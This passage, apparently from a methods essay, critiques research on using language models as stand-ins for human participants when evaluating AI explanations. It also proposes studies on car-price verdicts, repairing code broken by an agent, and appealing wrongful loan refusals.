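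The researchers expected models to reproduce only the order of the conditions from best to worst, not people's scores. They reasoned that a model's error doesn't change the order if it is about the same in every condition. Suppose people recover from 30% of mistakes with a recommendation alone and 40% with an explanation, while a model recovers from 80% and 88%. The model does far better than people, but the explanation still ranks first. The order can reverse only if the model's error differs between the conditions by more than the ten points that separate the human results.

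The rank correlation with the human order averaged 0.65 across models and studies, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It was highest for the films (0.76) and lowest for the loan suggestions (0.51). But three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, so without ties the correlation could take only four values, and a random order would give a positive correlation half the time. The analysis also treats the human order as certain, although people's accuracy differed little across the three conditions of the rule-learning study (59.0%, 61.4% and 63.6%).

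The method failed most clearly at improving a classifier. Only five of the 14 models had intervals entirely above zero, and for two of the Claude models the correlation was −0.5. The researchers found that models had difficulty interpreting the information and using feedback from earlier attempts. The method also had problems in inferring people's occupations from short biographies, because the models were so accurate without help that advice could make little difference. The researchers moved that result to an appendix.

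This last problem is serious because tests of explanations need to show whether readers who could be misled will catch a mistake, and a strong model that knows the answer isn't such a reader. The income task measured overall accuracy, not recovery from wrong advice, and its explanations were feature scores and similar cases, not persuasive prose. Kenny and colleagues also calculated that 100 responses per model are usually enough to reproduce the order that the model gives with all its data. That shows the order is stable, but a model can be consistently wrong about people.

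Kenny and colleagues do not expect the method to replace tests on human participants. Models could still be useful for finding unclear instructions, or for discarding the weakest of a dozen candidate explanations before people see the rest, because neither task requires an estimate of how many mistakes people will catch.

### One study for each claim

Used-car prices would be a good task for testing collaboration, because Mishra and colleagues have already had independent experts judge which listings are overpriced. Researchers could expand the pool to 160 listings, including 40 that a current model actually misjudged, and show each person 16 listings, four of them with wrong verdicts. One group would see the verdict alone, one a placebo, one the reasons for the verdict, and one the verdict with the best points on both sides. The last group would test whether the LSAT explanations worked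 because they covered every option. With 300 people in each group, each paid £2.50, basic pay would total £3,000. A bonus for right answers would give people a reason to check the verdicts. Researchers would register the prediction that points on both sides raise recovery above its level with the verdict alone, without lowering agreement. Some participants could return every week for a month.

A test of error diagnosis could have developers repair programs that a coding agent had left broken. They would get the raw log alone, the log with an AI-written explanation of the failure, or the log with the suspect lines highlighted and no explanation. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether explanations help more than highlighting. A repair would count as successful if the program passed hidden tests, so developers could not succeed just by repeating a wrong explanation. Half of the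 explanations and half of the highlights should come from cases where the AI had misdiagnosed the failure. Detecting a change from 40% to 60% in successful repairs takes about 94 repairs per condition, or 188 to test right and wrong diagnoses separately. If each developer makes six repairs, two in each condition, 94 developers would be enough. Some of the faults could be planted, as a rough check on whether developers find planted faults as often as the agent's own.

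To test accountability, a study could have participants apply for imaginary loans and receive refusals, about one in five of which would rest on a wrong entry in the lender's records. Each person would have documents with the correct figures and could pay 20 pence to appeal, winning £1 if the refusal was wrong. Appealing at random would break even on average, so participants could expect to gain money only by working out which refusals to contest.

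A stronger test would give one group no reasons, another a general description of the scoring system, a third the real reason, and a fourth a plausible reason written by a language model that had not seen the score. If everyone received five refusals, one of them wrong, about 90 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of wrong refusals that people contest. The general description might reduce appeals of every kind, as it seemed to in the Dublin experiment. The invented reason could do more damage, because someone told that her income is too low may check the figure, find it correct and give up, when the real mistake is in her payment record.
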